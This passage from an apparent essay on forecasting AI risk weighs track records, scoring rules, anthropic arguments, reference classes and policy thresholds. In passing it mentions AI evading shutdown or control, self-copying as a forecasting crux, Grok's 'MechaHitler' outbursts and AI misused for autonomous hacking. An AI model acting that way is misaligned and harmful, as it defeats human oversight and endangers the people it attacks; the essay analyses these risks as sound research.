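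He also cites more recent evidence, including the accuracy of Cotra and of Peter Wildeford, who came 14th in the AI Digest survey. He adds Aschenbrenner's forecast that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Investment was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion, so the forecast was 20% to 26% too low, but it was much closer than the forecasts of people who had expected the boom to end.

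Matthews works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which has long funded work on AI risk, so he has some interest in this conclusion. His examples are also selective. Cotra and Wildeford finished near the top of a field of 421 that included many people with similar views who did worse. The three people he names from the conference all became influential. A fuller record of the same community would include Yudkowsky's early forecasts.

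But he claims less than his title might suggest. He does not say the people he met were right about the probability of catastrophe, and he points out that they disagreed about it. He is still very sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year. He concludes that strange-sounding predictions from this group deserve a hearing. The record supports that, because people who took AI seriously in 2015 judged it better than those who dismissed it.

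The concerned side's correct forecasts are mostly about AI's capability, its importance and the investment in it. The sceptics' correct forecasts are mostly about its reliability and about dates that others set too early. Both sides underestimated how much money AI would attract. Cotra expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned, and Marcus doubted that investors would keep paying. None of this shows whether a very capable AI would obey its operators.

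### Danger forecasts with known outcomes

Only a few of the predictions in these records concern harm or dangerous behaviour and have an outcome that anyone can judge.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity | Yudkowsky, 1999 | Wrong |
| People would start to die in cases linked to chatbots | Marcus, 2022 | Right, from 2023 |
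| AI would spread harmful misinformation | Marcus, 2022 | It spread, but did less harm than he feared |
| A large cyberattack in 2025 might rely on generative AI | Marcus, low confidence | Arguable |
| AI able to cause a very serious incident would arrive in 2025 | Brundage | Likely false, according to Taylor |
| OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for hacking (60%), autonomy (65%) and weapons (30%) | AI Digest respondents | It raised all three |
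| By late 2025 AI would be good at hacking and able to help make biological weapons | *AI 2027* | Largely right |
| By late 2025 chatbots would no longer have unprompted outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | *AI 2027* | Doubtful |

Marcus, a sceptic about extinction, made the most clearly successful forecast about actual deaths. He also acknowledged that misinformation had done less damage than he expected. Whether his cyberattack forecast came true depends on what "large-scale" means. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, but had succeeded in only a few cases.

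Brundage's forecast is hard to grade for a different reason. He predicted capabilities that "could cause" billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, so the absence of such a disaster doesn't refute him. OpenAI's higher rating for weapons gives him some support. The survey respondents had also put a 40% chance on a higher rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so that forecast can't be graded.

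*AI 2027* correctly predicted that training AI to program and use the web would also make it good at hacking. Its self-assessment in early 2026 left open how well AI could hack without a person's help. Claude Mythos Preview then found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, and the tracker counts it as arriving about a year ahead of the scenario. The break-ins that summer removed any remaining doubt about AI's ability to hack on its own.

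The same authors were too hopeful about chatbots' behaviour. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". They call this only a potential counterexample to their prediction, because the prediction excluded cases in which users had deliberately provoked a model, and users were partly responsible for this one.

Cotra made one of the few dated forecasts about losing control of AI. In January she gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of 2026 a group of AI systems would be beyond anyone's control and able to withstand even the American military. That has not happened, with less than four weeks left. If it doesn't happen by the deadline, her Brier score on the question will be 0.000025, compared with 0 for a sceptic who gave it no chance.

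## What a track record can say about an unprecedented catastrophe

Like Cotra's 0.5%, any low forecast of a catastrophe will score almost the same as a forecast of zero if the catastrophe doesn't happen. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. If humanity survives to 2100, their Brier scores will be 0.00001 and 0.0009, both nearly perfect. A small error on one ordinary question would outweigh the difference. If AI does kill everyone, the experts will have the better score (0.94 against 0.99), but no one will be alive to compare the forecasts.

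### What quiet years are worth

Each year without a catastrophe is slightly more likely if the sceptics are right, so survival provides some evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and concerned forecasters took place in 2023, 77 years before its deadline. Suppose each group spread its median probability, 0.12% or 20%, evenly over those years. After four years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the sceptics by a factor of

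$$\frac{1-0.0012\times\frac{4}{77}}{1-0.20\times\frac{4}{77}}\approx\frac{0.9999}{0.9896}\approx1.01$$

Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should now be 50.3% confident in the sceptics. Survival to 2100 would raise that only to about 56%. Most concerned forecasters also expect little danger until AI is more capable than it is now, so the factor for the first four years is even closer to 1.

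Survival is stronger evidence against forecasts that disaster would come soon. The table compares the even spread with two invented forecasts that put half their probability in the first four years.

| Forecast for 2100 | Chance of catastrophe in the first four years | Factor in favour of the sceptics after four quiet years | What the forecaster should say then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread evenly | 1% | 1.01 | 19% |
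| 20%, half of it early | 10% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 90%, half of it early | 45% | 1.82 | 82% |

Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and expected half the danger early should nearly halve their estimate if that early period passes without catastrophe. Evan Hubinger has given a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within ten years, which is one of the few current forecasts that surviving those years could noticeably weaken.

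Forecasts of nuclear war show how easily an untested record can mislead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines 34 people's estimates, made in 1997, of the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons, gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in that time, so the specialists have the better record. The researchers then recalculated the scores for two imaginary histories.

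| | Brier, specialists | Brier, others | Log, specialists | Log, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

If either imagined war had happened, the specialists would have lost their lead. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the true risk of nuclear war was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without one.

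### How many forecasts a test would need

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. F is the better forecaster, but if they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better log score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score.

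These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. An even more extreme disagreement takes fewer. Suppose one person gives each of 300 similar, independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a chance of one in a million. If none of them happens, the evidence favours the second person by

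$$\frac{1}{0.99^{300}}\approx20$$

to one. So people can test very small probabilities when they have many similar events and an accurate record of the outcomes. For AI catastrophe, nobody has a list of 300 similar events, and people don't agree on what would belong on it.

### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Another objection is that our survival so far is not evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that people who rely on the historical record therefore underestimate catastrophic risk.

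If 100 planets each face a 50% chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors only one time in ten, about 50 will escape it. About five of the other 50 will still have inhabitants. Of the roughly 55 planets where someone can study history, only about five (9%) will have a catastrophe in their record, although the true risk was 50%.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this does not bias estimates of risk. The shadow in the title is the set of histories that nobody could observe. One good reason to agree is that a dangerous universe has fewer people to study the record. If the risk is 1%, about 99 of the 100 planets have inhabitants with a clean record, compared with 50 if the risk is 50%. Finding yourself alive with a clean record therefore favours the lower risk by about two to one. If you treat your own existence as a given, the ratio falls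 to 1.1 to one.

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is probably fine, though its author admits there is a high chance the paper missed something.

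The dispute matters for estimates based on millions of years of asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, but hardly for AI. Four years without a catastrophe favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.01, which would fall to 1 if survival were no evidence at all. The objection also doesn't apply to disasters that leave witnesses. If AI had killed a tenth of humanity, or had tried to seize power and failed, billions of people would know. The absence of such events is ordinary evidence, and forecasters can be scored on how well they predicted them.

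### Choosing a reference class

The reference class problem arises even on well-studied subjects. In 1988, Tetlock's forecasters considered 21 candidates for becoming openly declared nuclear powers, and three (India, Pakistan and North Korea) did so in the next 25 years, a base rate of 14%. If the list had included all 200 or so countries, including Iceland and Fiji, the base rate would have been 1.5%. Both figures are correct, but anyone who followed the subject knew that Iceland was not a candidate. With AI, even specialists disagree about which cases are relevant.

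One defensible reference class is major new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. If an event has not happened in any of $n$ cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a probability of $1/(n+2)$ in the next case. If you count 100 major technologies, the rule gives about a 1% chance that the next one causes extinction.

The concerned group in the 2023 study used another defensible reference class, the arrival of a more intelligent species. Its base rate is far higher, and this illustration uses 50%.

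Each class leaves out something important. Earlier technologies did not make plans or work on their own successors, and mammoths did not design or test the people who hunted them and could not switch them off. A third option is to count the deaths that AI has caused so far. titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But the count would describe today's AI, not the systems people fear.

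You can also combine the classes. If you give the species class a weight of $w$ and the technology class the rest, then

$$P(\text{extinction})=w\times50\%+(1-w)\times1\%$$

A weight of 1% on the species class gives an answer of about 1.5%, and a weight of 10% gives 5.9%. The answer depends mostly on the weight, and a good record of forecasting elections or benchmarks doesn't show that a person has chosen that weight well. Evidence about AI systems can help more. If these systems regularly evaded control and competed with people for resources, the comparison with a rival species would be more convincing.

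### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these works here. The past cases are too different. On theory, they contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of recorded small ones, and physicists can calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI. A good record doesn't help either, because skill may not carry over to such a different subject. For example, someone brilliant at forecasting elections would still need to give evidence for a prediction that aliens will land within a year.

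They also note that the estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. They suspect the estimates are too high overall, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. In their view, before a government limits anyone's freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models, it needs a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject. They favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

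The main reply is that a government can't avoid assuming a number. Suppose a rule would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth, and the government is willing to spend $10 million to save one life. With eight billion people alive, the rule is worth its cost if the risk is above

$$\frac{10^{12}}{0.1\times(8\times10^{9})\times10^{7}}=0.0125\%$$

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not anyone writes the figure down. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, similarly says that people who debate policy already rely on unstated forecasts, which makes it hard to see where they disagree. But he admits that nobody knows how to get reliable estimates of very small probabilities from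 people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to have a rough number in mind. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

The reply works best for cheap measures. If the rule cost $1 billion, it would be worthwhile at a risk of about one in eight million, and the dispute over probabilities would hardly matter. If it cost $100 trillion, the risk would have to exceed 1.25%. That is between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, so the answer would depend on which group is right. Some people would set the threshold much lower. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policy as a 25% chance.

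The calculation also assumes that the rule reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase it. If they are right, no estimate of the danger, however high, would justify the restriction. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a policy would raise it. That objection is fair, and it applies equally to people who are confident that restrictions would help.

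### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. Six of the concerned participants in the 2023 study lowered their estimates of the risk during the project. Three said this was because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention after OpenAI released GPT-4. If people keep acting on such warnings and no catastrophe follows, sceptics and concerned forecasters will disagree about whether the warnings were false alarms or helped prevent one.

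Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why AI is a difficult case. You can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it, or how much the climate will warm if nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it is unclear what would happen if nobody took precautions. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless for this purpose. That goes too far, because forecasters can still estimate how much difference a particular precaution would make.

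Forecasters should state in advance how much a preventive measure would change their forecast. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of disaster without a certain law and 5% with it, and thinks the law has an even chance of passing. Their overall forecast is 12.5%. If the law passes, a grader should score only the 5%, and the forecaster can't invent an excuse later.

When nobody recorded such forecasts, it can help to tell an averted harm from a false alarm if we know whether people changed their behaviour in time, whether those who did nothing suffered, and whether anyone confirmed the cause independently. The ozone warning does well on these tests, but the evidence on the year 2000 bug is mixed, because countries that did little about it also had few serious problems.

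Developers can run a similar test on AI by putting a model through the same sealed exercise many times, with and without a safeguard, and counting how often it does something harmful. If it behaves just as well without the safeguard, the warning behind that safeguard looks weaker. If it causes harm only when the safeguard is off, the safeguard is probably preventing that harm. This method can test small dangers, but nobody could safely use it on a model that might really escape.

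### The search for near-term cruxes

The 2023 study examined whether anything that might happen by 2030 would bring the two groups closer together. Its 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen only from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not the reason they had changed their minds.

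Participants suggested questions that might be cruxes. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was, and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened and if it didn't. One of the best was the METR question, whether testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower it only to about 0.09% if it didn't:

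$$0.01\times1\%+0.99\times0.09\%\approx0.1\%$$

The sceptics therefore expected to learn very little from the answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Most of the other leading cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared mostly about progress in alignment research, but also about whether major powers would fight a war lasting at least a year, which might set off a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030.

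The 1.2-point figure understates how useful the METR question is, because it averages over both answers and the sceptics were nearly certain the answer would be "no". A "yes" would raise their estimate tenfold, enough to change their advice to a government considering a policy worth adopting at any risk above 0.5%.

However, much of the disagreement concerns events far beyond 2030. When the participants estimated the year by which AI would have displaced people as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic could therefore be right about everything up to 2030 and still be wrong about 2100. The groups also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, and that disagreement affects much more than their views on AI. With only 11 people on each side, though, the study can't rule out better cruxes, and the researchers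 have invited others to find some.

### Accuracy over decades

Most of the study's short-run questions will have answers in 2030, and one group may turn out to have forecast much better than the other. Whether its forecasts for 2100 would then deserve more trust depends on how well accuracy lasts over long periods. Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on this in 2019, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why he learned so little. Many old forecasts were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with.

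The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, mostly asked about events one to six months away, though a few questions stayed open longer. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at telling which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were roughly as accurate as they were 125 days before the close. That is encouraging for forecasts about a year ahead, but forecasts about 2100 look more than 70 years ahead.

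The best evidence on longer periods is the study by Tetlock and colleagues, which scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over 5, 10 and 25 years. They compared specialists with well-educated people from other fields on two subjects, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others (lower is better), and they remained more accurate over 25 years. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no real difference. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

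The researchers suggest that building a nuclear bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while borders depend on politics, which people understand less well. In 1997, one forecaster named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about and thought North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

This is real evidence of long-range skill, but the study was small. Only four nuclear weapons specialists took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Three countries account for all the nuclear successes, so a few different government decisions could have changed the result.

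The study also shows that a good track record may be of little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The specialists scored better on the spread of nuclear weapons, but they put the risk of nuclear war by 2097 at 40%, and the others put it at 42%, so trusting the specialists more would barely change your estimate. The 2022 tournament presents much the same problem, because accuracy and beliefs about risk were almost uncorrelated.

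AI catastrophe also lacks the precedents that helped make the spread of nuclear weapons predictable. By 1988 several countries had built bombs, so specialists knew what a weapons programme looked like and how long it took. People who study loss of control over AI have no completed case to learn from.

### What AI forecasters have yet to show

AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they now probably match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In a separate contest in the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*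 (Wilson, 2026).

Part of the AI systems' success may come from market prices set by people. *The copier line* examines 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and finds that none had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were shown. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that anyone could answer some of the supposedly hard questions from sports databases or climate records. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but both objections are reasonable. A system that mostly copies market prices would help little on a question that has no market.

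The tests also cover short periods. All 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament resolved between January and May of that year. A trustworthy 20-year record will take about 20 years to build, because researchers can't just test today's models on past decades. The models may already know what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that this kind of leak has made several claims of superhuman forecasting unreliable.

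Questions about AI danger are often conditional, such as whether a disaster would be less likely if governments required a certain safeguard. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved but are still behind the best human forecasters. Forecasts of AI progress are also weak. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

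The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which shows how often each outcome follows and how much the decision mattered. In principle, they could score forecasts of a civilisation's destruction in the same way, since the game can start again afterwards. That would test skill at predicting rare disasters. However, Freeciv has fixed rules that a forecaster can learn, and nobody has shown that success in the game carries over to the real world.
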